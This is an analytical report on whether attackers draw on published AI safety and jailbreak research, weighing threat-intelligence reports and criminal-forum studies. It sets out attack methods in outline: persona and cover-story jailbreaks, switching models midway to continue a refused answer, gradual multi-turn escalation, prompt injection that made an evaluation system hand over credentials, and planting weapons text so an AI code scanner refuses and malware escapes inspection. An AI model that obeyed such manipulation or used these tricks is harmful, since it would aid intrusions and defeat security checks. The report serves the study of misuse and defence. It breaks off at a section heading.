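# Do malicious actors use published AI safety and evaluation research?

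## What is the roadmap concern, and what would count as evidence for it?

The roadmap concern is the worry that published AI safety and evaluation research shows malicious actors what to attempt, with which model and by what method. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a bomb or running a phishing campaign. Researchers inside and outside those companies test how well the refusals hold, and many publish their findings. Some of this work describes jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads it follows them against its user's interest.

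The concern covers several kinds of publication. An attack paper demonstrates a way to make an AI system misbehave. An evaluation report describes tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The concern also covers the code, lists of prompts and proofs of concept that researchers release with their papers and reports. A proof of concept is working code or a worked demonstration that shows an attack is possible.

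*Position* (2026), an essay on alignment research as a "censor's toolkit", warns that a malicious actor could use the techniques for making models follow their developers' intentions to build a machine for censorship. This worry is related to the roadmap concern but falls outside it, because the danger comes from a safety technique working as designed and doesn't require anyone to learn how to break anything.

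### Who voices the concern, and who doubts it

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (as reproduced in *Types of information hazards*). He distinguished data hazards, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details, and attention hazards, where pointing at something raises the risk even though the facts are already public. *Information hazards* adds that showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it. In these terms, a ready-to-paste jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, the news that fictional framings get past a model's refusals is an idea hazard, and a table ranking well-known models by their skill in virology is mostly an attention hazard.

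*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) applied the idea to tests of dangerous capabilities and listed what a tester might give away:

- results, which could spur investment in weapons programmes by showing that something works;
- test datasets, on which somebody else could train a model;
- elicitation techniques, meaning the prompting and extra training that draw an ability out of a model;
- the dangerous models that researchers sometimes train on purpose.

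*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share. Tech Policy Press' *No Safety Without Standards* warns that a detailed account of past jailbreaks could become an information hazard.

AI developers have voiced the roadmap concern too. In its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information from tests of models' biology knowledge into material for the public, for trusted experts, and for the few parties who can act on it. The Forum wants reports to name the models tested without drawing "undue attention to especially vulnerable models". It would keep details of how to exploit a specific model private until the developer has fixed the flaw or a set time, perhaps twelve months, has passed. The experts it consulted disagreed about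 whether to publish elicitation techniques, though many favored doing so.

These are all warnings about what could happen, but some researchers have acted on them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested twelve known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) and withheld the prompts, templates, code and even the identity of the techniques. They did this partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers can train against a public test set and so inflate their scores. Their criterion for disclosure, which is useful, is whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

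Such restraint is uncommon in at least one part of the field. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, revised in 2026, audited 54 papers that present AI agents able to break into computer systems on their own. In 57% of the papers, the researchers mentioned that their work could be misused, and in 15% they reported a concrete step against misuse. Half of the papers came with public code or offensive prompts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical alignment papers should routinely include a short assessment of misuse risk, but going by this audit, researchers acknowledge risks much more often than they act on them. The audit measures what attackers could get for free, not whether any of them got it.

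The roadmap concern has long had doubters. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount the objections in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model built to write fake news, reasoning that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that partial secrecy was futile.

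Newer papers use the same reasoning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that malicious users already have the means because most jailbreak code is public. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate what AI search tools cite, similarly defends its own publication by arguing that firms already sell the service and that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do. The researchers still withheld their content templates. Some people want developers to publish more than they do now, including test results from before a company adds its safeguards as well as after, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. A reader worried about giving attackers a roadmap would want such figures left out of a system card.

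Rando makes a different complaint in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, which is that most new jailbreak papers only slightly raise the success rate of attacks on a well-known weakness. If that is right, the typical attack paper would help little if an attacker already knows the older trick, and the roadmap concern applies mainly to the occasional paper that introduces a new one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively share the concern, and expect publication to be bad for security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". Computer security researchers publish software flaws because a patch is usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Many misuses of AI instead exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Their judgement is about the combined effect on attackers and defenders. Whether attackers use the publications at all is a narrower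 question, and evidence that they do would not show that publishing was a mistake.

### Four steps from a publication to an attack

For a publication to have helped an attacker, all of the following must have happened:

1. The attacker learned that the publication existed.
2. The attacker understood it.
3. The attacker reproduced the method, or acted on the finding.
4. The attacker gained something not available otherwise.

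Many people will learn about a method from a news story, a forum summary or a chatbot's answer, without reading the paper. Their ability to use it then depends on what the researchers released. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that working code is most useful to people of modest skill, while a strong scientific insight is most useful to skilled people who could not quite have reached it themselves. Attempts to reproduce a method can also fail for mundane reasons, such as the developer having since changed the model.

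Evaluation reports and system cards often contain no method to reproduce, so the third step is to act on a finding, such as by choosing the model that did best on a dangerous task. A description of safeguards could also help a malicious actor, since knowing how a detector works makes it easier to evade.

Most of the argument is about the last step, whether the attacker would have had the method without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession." The attacker might have discovered the method alone, heard it from other attackers, or found it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that last possibility when deciding whether to publish, and ask instead what rule they would want for the whole field. Suppose ten papers describe the same trick. Each adds nothing given the other nine, but together they may have taught it to every attacker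 who uses it. So evidence that a single paper made no difference doesn't show that the practice of publishing is harmless.

An attacker's chance of completing all four steps is the product of the chances at each step, so it shrinks quickly. With even odds at every step, one attacker in sixteen would complete all four. But the concern requires only one attacker to succeed. To take invented figures, if 5,000 malicious readers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all four steps, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%.

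### Different attackers read different things

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Where that zone lies depends on who is attacking and what the publication offers. The expectations below are reasonable, but the record may contradict them.

Casual jailbreakers break models for fun, for status or to get content that a model refuses to write. They have time, share freely and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, so they may not need papers. Criminals who trade on forums want something that works today, so a ready-made prompt or tool suits them better than a paper. Many may skip jailbreaking altogether by running an uncensored model, an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. An organised group, such as a ransomware gang, can assign a member to read research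 and turn it into tools for the rest.

State hackers are the most likely to follow the technical literature closely, and also the most likely to have invented the method already. The analysis should also cover less capable actors, since Shevlane and Dafoe warn against singling out the most capable when the whole population of wrongdoers matters. Few terrorists or lone violent offenders could reproduce a technical attack, so for them the attention hazard looks more serious than the method. People who make this argument often cite a 1999 al-Qaeda memo on biological weapons. Terrorists and lone offenders are also rare, so a handful of cases is a poor guide to their habits.

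### Grading the evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about any misuse of AI: whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Attack papers and evaluation reports mostly answer the first two. Evidence for the roadmap concern has to show that someone misused a system in practice and that they learned how from a publication.

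Evidence supports that further claim if we would be more likely to see it if the attacker had learned from the publication than if they had not. The greater the difference, the stronger the evidence. By this measure, the evidence falls into four grades, from strongest to weakest.

**Traced use** means that a copied text, a code signature, a record of reading or the attacker's own statement ties an attack to a particular publication or research tool. It is the only grade of evidence that can establish the link by itself, but other explanations are still possible. The attacker and the researchers may have copied the same text from a common source, a signature in a server log may come from a security firm testing its own client with a public tool, and an attacker's statement may be a boast. Even a perfect trace covers only the first three steps, because it cannot show what the attacker would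 have achieved without the publication.

**Matching technique** means that an attack resembles a published one, with nothing to show that the attacker got it from there. Most claims that criminals "use" a research method probably belong here, and the rival explanations are strong:

- Independent invention. Asking a model to play a villain in a story is an obvious trick, and thousands of people could think of it. A long string of optimised gibberish is much harder to hit upon, so a match there counts for more.
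- A common source. Maple and colleagues drew their techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A criminal whose prompt resembles one of theirs may have found it where they did.
- Researchers copying attackers. Some papers document what people were already doing. The date to look for is that of the earliest known use, which may fall well before the date of the paper.

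**Closeness in time** means that attacks appear or increase soon after a publication. This can happen even if attackers didn't use the publication. Researchers and attackers may both start working on a new model or product feature in the same month, or researchers may publish because attacks are already rising. The publication may also have taught defenders what to look for, so that they detect more attacks even though the number of attacks hasn't risen.

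**Silence** is the weakest grade of evidence, and it counts against the concern. It means finding no sign of use in places where use would show, such as criminal forums and threat-intelligence reports, in which companies or agencies describe attackers they have observed. Its strength depends on how visible use would be. If four in five attackers who used a paper would leave a trace in such a place, finding none is about five times as likely when there was no use as when there was. If only one in ten would, the ratio is about 1.1 and the silence is almost no evidence. The use could always have happened out of view, and how often that occurs is a large, separate question.

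### An invented example

Suppose a university group publishes a jailbreak in March that wraps a forbidden request in a fake insurance form, and in May a chatbot company finds an account that is writing phishing emails. So far, the only evidence of a link is that the two events happened close together. The research group and the account's user could both have got the idea from a form-filling feature that the company launched in February.

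The company reads the account's prompts and finds insurance forms, so the case is now one of matching technique. An analyst then notices that the forms spell "claimant" as "claiment" and "policy" as "pollicy", as does the form in the paper's appendix. Two people rarely make the same pair of mistakes by accident, so this looks like traced use. Then somebody finds the same form, misspellings included, in a forum post from the previous November. The researchers had collected it there, and the criminal may have done the same. The misspellings still prove that the criminal copied the form, but not that the paper was the source.

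Now suppose that there was no forum post, and that police find the paper on the criminal's laptop with notes in the margin. The first three steps hold. But the laptop also contains equally good phishing emails from January, which the criminal wrote with an uncensored model. The criminal read, understood and used the paper, but got nothing from it that the uncensored model had not already provided.

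## What do threat-intelligence reports show about where attackers get their methods?

AI companies can read the conversations of people who use their chatbots to plan break-ins. Their investigators look for such accounts, ban them and publish some of what they find. These threat-intelligence reports show outsiders how attackers work, and some include information about where an attacker's method came from.

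In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that it starts with government-backed hackers it already tracks through technical signals, and looks for the same signals among users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Analysts then review the prompts with help from a language model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, selects the "most notable and novel" cases its investigators have found, and warns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that they aren't typical of misuse.

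Neither company publishes a random sample of cases, so nobody can use these reports to estimate what share of attackers learned from a publication. But both companies favour cases involving skilled groups and unusual techniques, and investigators would be most likely to notice methods taken from research papers in such cases, if attackers were using them.

Threat-intelligence reports provide much better evidence of copying than of learning, because investigators see what a user types but not what the user read beforehand. They can recognise a jailbreak prompt copied word for word from a website, and they can identify a source when the user names a tool or pastes in a document for the model to explain. But a person who read an attack paper and wrote a new prompt based on its idea would look the same as a person who thought of the idea alone.

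### Pasted jailbreak prompts

The clearest evidence of copying is in Google's January 2025 report. The research covered 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but investigators saw only a "handful" of cases of anyone trying a publicly available jailbreak prompt. The attackers pasted in the prompt and changed its final instruction to ask for something like basic ransomware, which Gemini refused to provide.

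One of these attackers, a government-backed group, used public jailbreak prompts to ask Gemini for help with two coding tasks. The first was to encode text from a file and write it to an executable, a file that a computer can run as a program. Gemini supplied Python code that converted text from one common encoding to another, but refused when the group asked for the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group also used a different public jailbreak prompt to request a tool for a distributed denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. Gemini refused again, and the group abandoned the session.

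The attackers clearly copied prompts, but Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say who wrote them or whether they ever appeared in a research paper. The one example it reproduces comes from a collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, posted by a user called elder-plinius, and it doesn't say that the attackers used that prompt. The case therefore falls short of traced use. The attackers also gained almost nothing. Google's staff can find prompts on GitHub too and train Gemini to refuse them, so a famous jailbreak prompt may be a poor choice for an attacker unless it is very new.

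When Gemini refused, other attackers simply rephrased the request or sent it again. Google's investigators saw no "original or persistent attempts" to attack the model through prompts. They would probably have noticed the long strings of optimised gibberish that the methods in some attack papers produce, and they reported none, which is some evidence that attackers weren't using those methods.

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models, mostly to look things up, translate text and get help with code. The companies had not yet seen any particularly novel techniques. A group has little need for a jailbreak if it only wants a translation or a working script.

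### Cover stories

By late 2025, Google's investigators had found attackers who got past Gemini's refusals by lying about themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which players practise breaking into computers, and Gemini provided useful information. After that, the hacker began many prompts with the same claim, using it to get help with phishing, break-ins and web shells, which are small programs that give an intruder control of a web server.

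In this exchange, the hacker asked directly, was refused, then tried a cover story and reused it after it worked. The hacker may have heard of the trick beforehand, but trial and error explains the exchange well enough without a paper as the source.

An Iranian state-backed group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros told similar lies, claiming to be a student finishing a university project or somebody writing a paper on cybersecurity. It also asked Gemini for help with one of its own scripts without removing the address of its control server or its encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign. A group this careless probably would not have disguised a prompt it had copied from a publication.

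Other attackers have told Gemini that they are security professionals, or instructed it to act as one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a Chinese group, APT31, that told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert, claimed to be testing a new tool, and asked for analysis of ways to break into specific American targets. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group called UNC2814 that told the model to act as a senior security auditor while the group searched for flaws in routers and other devices. The report calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking".

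Researchers have published many jailbreaks that, like these cover stories, rely on a role or a fictional setting. The similarity is very weak evidence that attackers used this research, because we would expect to see such cover stories even if no attacker had read a jailbreak paper. Real security auditors describe themselves to chatbots in the same words, and ordinary advice on writing prompts recommends giving the model an expert role. Google's investigators note that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless if a real competitor had sent them.

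Anthropic's best-known case follows the same pattern. In November 2025, the company reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign with little human direction. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive tests. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools for the intrusions. Neither the false story nor the tools suggest that the group drew on AI safety research.

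Outside security specialists criticised Anthropic's account because it lacked technical indicators, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that others could use to check it. If they are right to be cautious about how much Claude did by itself, that affects the importance of the case more than what it shows about where attackers get their methods, since the cover story and the open-source tools are both familiar from other cases. Anthropic did publish indicators for several operations in its September 2026 report.

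The same report includes attackers who worked around Claude's objections in the middle of a task. One, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, used Claude to help run a radio station's propaganda and got around two objections with methods a propagandist already knows. The operator had Claude score the staff's articles partly on their politics, and when Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to help provoke the security forces into acting against real people by naming them as militants, the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

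Some attackers don't need a jailbreak because they ask only for pieces that look harmless. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group examined HONESTCUE, malware that sends prompts to Gemini and runs the code Gemini returns. One of its prompts asks for a short program that downloads a file and opens it. The group notes that such a request is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know how the code will be used. Some attack papers describe splitting a harmful task into harmless parts, but programmers routinely divide up their work this way, so attackers may not have learned the method from research.

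### Software flaws, bug reports and public tools

There is far better evidence that attackers use published research, but most of it concerns research on ordinary software. According to Google's January 2025 report, the Iranian group APT42 asked Gemini for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and researched flaws in particular products. In late 2025, a user whom Google's investigators think belonged to the Chinese group APT41 repeatedly gave Gemini the introductory pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples of how to use them. These requests show the user consulting published material and using Gemini to understand it.

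By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that APT45, a hacking group, had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and check whether proofs of concept for them worked. The investigators think the group built up a stock of attacks that would have been impractical to manage without AI.

Other attackers experimented with a GitHub project called wooyun-legacy. It packages lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerability reports, which the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016, into an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The reports give the model examples of how experienced people find flaws and steer it towards problems it might otherwise overlook. People wrote these reports to get the flaws fixed, at a time when chatbots could not have used them. Their later use by attackers shows how hard it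 can be to judge whether a publication is dangerous, since that requires guessing what readers will be able to do with it years later.

Anthropic's investigators found similar habits. Chinese-speaking operators in a group they call GTG-10007, two of them undergraduates, set Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Claude guessed at flaws using earlier proofs of concept and a knowledge base it had built up over time, then wrote attacks and tested them on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. An attacker linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters appeared to collect submissions from HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people who report flaws, to learn about specific targets. The attacker also claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies it was extorting.

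In November 2026, Google's investigators reported that attackers can work out how to attack a program from its security updates. Press accounts of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describe a system called exploit_agent, which compares a program's code before and after an update, identifies what the update fixed, and writes an attack that will work on any machine without the update. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that exploit_agent was connected to attacks on French media, entertainment and education websites.

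This danger is greater for open-weight models than for chatbots that run on a company's own servers. When a company fixes a jailbreak in a chatbot it hosts, the fix reaches every user at once, so attackers who later read about the jailbreak have no outdated copies to try it on. People can keep running an old version of an open-weight model for years, as they can with ordinary software.

Attackers also use public tools that find and exploit weaknesses with AI. Anthropic's investigators name PentAGI, a freely available system in which several AI agents carry out an attack together, and say that several of the operations they studied ran on such systems or on versions of them. Google's investigators saw a suspected Chinese group use two others, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google's November report added an intrusion into the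 American space industry in which the attacker used an open-source tool called CAIRN, according to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*. These cases count as traced use because the investigators identify the tool. But the tools are for breaking into computer systems, so the cases don't show whether anyone learned to defeat a model's safeguards by reading about it.

Investigators have caught attackers pasting in documentation, testing published proofs of concept and naming the tools they were trying, but similar evidence is lacking for AI safety papers. If attackers were using jailbreak papers in the same way, we might expect investigators to have caught some of that too.

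A good objection to this argument is that someone who wants to jailbreak Gemini has an obvious reason not to ask Gemini how, whereas attackers ask a chatbot about software flaws because they want its help exploiting them. Would-be jailbreakers could read the paper elsewhere, or discuss it with an open-weight model on their own computer. The lack of such questions in the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if attackers did all their reading where the companies could see it. I would still expect a few to ask anyway, since some attackers are careless enough to paste their own encryption keys into a chatbot.

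Some attackers may have learned their methods from a threat-intelligence report. In November 2025, Anthropic described how the GTG-1002 operators had organised their largely autonomous attacks. In September 2026, it reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The only evidence that the first report contributed to the spread is the timing, and there are other good explanations. Public tools such as PentAGI offer much the same arrangement to anyone who downloads them, and AI models became more capable between the two reports.

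### Attacks on AI systems themselves

The roadmap concern is most directly about attacks on AI models and the products built on them. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that during 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones, by the government-backed groups or propaganda operations it tracks. Google must be using "direct attacks" in a narrow sense, since its own reports describe state hackers using cover stories to try to get round the models' safeguards. Even so, if state hackers had been systematically applying published research on attacking models, it would be surprising for Google to have seen no direct attacks.

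Google (2026) found many attempts at model extraction by private companies and researchers. In model extraction, which Google calls "a type of corporate espionage", somebody sends a model large numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. In one campaign, Google counted more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see.

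Extraction uses distillation, a standard technique for training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation has many legitimate uses, and Google sells products that do it. Extraction therefore matches published research, but mostly research on how to build models efficiently. A company able to train its own model would know about distillation even if nobody had published a paper on model theft.

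In 2026, investigators began to report attacks that more closely resemble those in the AI security literature. A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, placed malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system followed them and handed over the credentials it held, including keys to several companies' models. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but failed to get it.

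This is prompt injection, and it worked on at least one company. Researchers had been publishing demonstrations of it for years, so the criminals could easily have learned it from them. They could also have learned it from news coverage, other criminals or their own experiments. Anthropic doesn't identify a source in its account of the attack, so the technique is only known to match published research. The attack is still better evidence of a link to research than the cover stories are, because almost anybody might pretend to be a student, while planting instructions for a company's AI system requires some understanding of how these systems go wrong.

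Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, and activity in criminal communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). It describes a trick that exploits a model's safety training. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news article, a criminal group called TeamPCP hid comments about making biological or nuclear weapons inside malicious code. Some companies use a language model to scan code for threats. When the model reached the comments, it refused to process the file, and the malicious code escaped inspection.

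Anyone who has seen a chatbot refuse a question could invent this trick, but it is distinctive enough to justify searching for an earlier published description.

The most suggestive case for the roadmap concern involves a Chinese espionage group that Google calls UNC6508. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google's investigators as writing that the group was "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". A group doing this would probably read the published literature, which is large, free and easy to find. But the passage doesn't identify anything the group read, and it describes research, not an attack. At most, it suggests the group has taken the first step or two towards using a publication.

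Ynet reports that UNC6508 steals AI research from universities and from medical and defence institutions in North America. Leaving a finding unpublished may therefore not keep it from the group. UNC6508 also runs open models on computing systems it has broken into, so it could try out a published attack without any AI company having a record of the prompts.

Investigators at Anthropic and Google say that attackers mostly rely on known methods. None of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 account of cyberattacks depended on a technique that was entirely new to defenders. In November, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that "for the most part, attackers aren't using new groundbreaking methods" to break into systems. These statements suggest that attackers are slow to adopt new ideas when old ones still work, which gives defenders some time to respond to a publication.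 They don't settle the matter in favour of publishing, because methods become known partly through publication and attackers could still use today's new research in a few years.

The table grades each report by how firmly it ties attackers' methods to a publication or a public tool.

| Report | Period | Where the methods came from | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, January 2025 | 2024 | Public jailbreak prompts, rephrasing and repetition | Copying shown, but no research publication identified |
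| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | 2025 | Cover stories, one of them apparently found by trial and error | Weak matching technique |
| Anthropic, November 2025 (GTG-1002) | 2025 | A false claim to be doing security tests; open-source tools | Weak matching technique for the cover story |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Mainly late 2025 | Expert roles, documentation for open-source tools, distillation | Traced use of public tools; matching technique for extraction |
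| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Early 2026 | Expert roles, old bug reports, published flaws and proofs of concept | Traced use of research on ordinary software |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Public AI hacking tools; no source identified for the prompt injection | Traced use of public tools; matching technique for the injection |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026 | Mainly mid-2026 | No source identified for the refusal trick or for UNC6508's research on models | Possible matching technique |
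| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Open-source AI hacking tools and security updates | Traced use of public tools |

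## What do members of criminal forums share about AI, and where does it come from?

Attackers have good reason to hide their reading from AI companies, but less reason to hide it from each other. On criminal forums, people trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice under assumed names. They explain their methods, argue about which tools work, and sometimes mention where they found an idea. Some forums let anyone join, while others require an invitation or vet applicants.

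Academics have read thousands of these conversations to learn how criminals are adopting AI. They weren't testing the roadmap concern, so they mention research papers only in passing.

### Research papers on the forums

The most direct evidence that forum members see attack papers comes from Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They studied 163 conversations from January to July 2025, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors to 21 forums. Nearly half the conversations came from XSS and Exploit.in, which they describe as elite forums that admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting.

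Most discussions of jailbreaking explained general principles, such as giving the model a role in a world with different rules, or supplied ready-to-paste prompts. But some members shared academic papers on new jailbreaking methods and considered how criminals might apply them. In the example that Dupont and colleagues print, a member of XSS posted the title of the paper *InfoFlood*, with a link, on 9 July 2025. The paper, which appeared online that June, describes a way to jailbreak models by overloading them with information.

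The post shows that news of an attack paper reached a criminal forum within about a month, which is the first of the four steps from a publication to an attack. Members who discussed criminal applications had probably also taken the second step and understood at least the main idea. Dupont and colleagues don't report that anybody tried a method from a paper, or that such a method gave members anything they couldn't have got from the ready-made prompts on the same forums.

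Dupont and colleagues don't say how many posts shared papers. The percentages they give for their themes are consistent with a total of 250 labels, 32 of them for jailbreaking. If that is right, papers came up in some of about thirty jailbreaking conversations. A few posts could still matter, because one member who reads research can pass an idea to many who don't. Dupont and colleagues use a theory of how innovations spread in which a small group tries new things first and influences what everyone else hears about.

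The person who posted the *InfoFlood* link may have had that role. The researchers replaced members' names with invented ones, and the name on this post, "threader", also appears on several others. In one, threader explains a news story about a criminal chatbot. In another, threader advises members to treat every new chat with an AI like police questioning, which supports the suspicion that attackers conceal their intentions from AI companies. If one person wrote all these posts, they were a well-informed regular who kept other members up to date.

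Threader may also not have been a criminal. Dupont and colleagues warn that analysts from governments and security firms pose as criminals on these forums and must contribute regularly to keep members' trust. A link to a public paper would be an ideal contribution for such an analyst because it looks expert and reveals nothing secret.

How the researchers chose conversations also limits what they could find. They worked with Flare Systems, which monitors criminal forums and sells threat intelligence, and one of the three works there. They asked Flare's AI search tool how people were discussing AI and its malicious uses, received 12,707 threads, and kept the 163 whose summaries looked relevant. They excluded sexual imagery, schemes for automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free AI tools. They also labelled some posts as tutorials or attempts to learn skills, which together made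 up 8% of the labels, but left them out of the article to limit its scope. Members would probably be most likely to mention what they had been reading in those posts.

The researchers covered in this section report no forum posts that link to or quote from a system card or evaluation report. When members compared models, they mostly relied on reputation and their own attempts. They thought the Chinese model DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak and Claude was hard.

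One exchange does show a member drawing a conclusion from a developer's safety work. In May 2025, somebody on Exploit.in offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Another member replied that Claude was difficult to break, citing its developers' recent offer of $15,000 to $20,000 to anyone who could do it. The member had heard about a public test of Claude's safeguards and took it as a sign of their strength. The roadmap concern predicts the opposite effect, though someone who heard that a model had failed such a test might be encouraged.

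### The CrimeBB archive

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) covers far more conversations. The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "LLM", "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

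Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. None of those 11 topics had more than 100 threads in a month. Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates and 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603. One of the two researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours looking through the forums themselves.

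Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in jailbreaking. Members asked for and shared jailbreak prompts, mainly for ChatGPT and other well-known models. But they found "no notable discussion" of complex adversarial prompting, or of using a victim's own AI systems against it. Beyond news stories, members hardly discussed disrupting businesses' chatbots. The only practical discussion of exploiting companies' use of AI was a little talk about websites with badly written AI code.

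Members grew more frustrated with jailbreaks after late 2024, complaining that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, where old jailbreaks keep working, and shared well-established jailbreaks. These models are slower and less capable, and they need expensive hardware.

These complaints suggest that a published prompt soon stops working against a hosted chatbot. If a paper takes months to write and researchers warn the developer before publishing it, its example prompts would often have stopped working by the time criminals read it. The general method could last longer, since a reader who understands it can write new prompts, but that is harder than copying and pasting. The members who moved to offline models took the easier course and went back to old jailbreaks.

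For a second sample, Hughes and colleagues extended the archive search to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January 2026, many members began using Claude for programming, much as legitimate programmers did. Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods grew more elaborate. One member described starting a task with a cheaper Google model and then switching to Claude, which would continue from the first model's answer instead of refusing. The member claimed this worked for most prompts.

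Researchers have published similar attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The forum member's trick is therefore a matching technique, though the match is fairly weak. Somebody could easily have discovered the trick by accident, because programmers often switch models partway through a job to save money.

In late 2025, another member advised starting with a harmless subject, such as how databases work, and moving gradually towards attacking them, rather than asking a model outright to drop its restrictions. Attack papers describe jailbreaks that escalate over several turns in this way. But the member explained the method differently, saying that jailbreaking is "just social engineering", the hacker's term for manipulating people into giving something away. Forum members have been doing that for decades, and someone who can talk a receptionist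 into revealing a password doesn't need a paper to think of trying the same thing on a chatbot.

Hughes and colleagues don't report any posts that link to research papers, though Dupont and colleagues found some on other forums. The difference may be real, since CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone and their members may be less skilled than those on XSS and less interested in research. But the one post that Dupont and colleagues print comes from XSS, which supplied 30% of their conversations, so its origin could easily be chance even if members of every forum shared papers equally often.

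The Cambridge team could also have missed such posts, or seen them and left them out. They picked most of the threads they read closely with a language model set to find discussion of programming and hacking with AI, not jailbreaks. They chose the remaining 600 in other ways. If one AI-related thread in 500 linked to an attack paper, the archive would hold nearly 200 such threads, but a random sample of 600 would still miss all of them about three times in ten. The 20,000 further discussions make it more likely that the researchers came across some, if they existed. But their questions were about skills, profits and forum culture, so they might not have noted a stray link to a paper.

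Their silence is therefore reasonable evidence that members of open forums don't regularly discuss attack papers, but much weaker evidence that nobody there reads them. Members may also keep their best methods to themselves.

### Criminal chatbots and the prompts inside them

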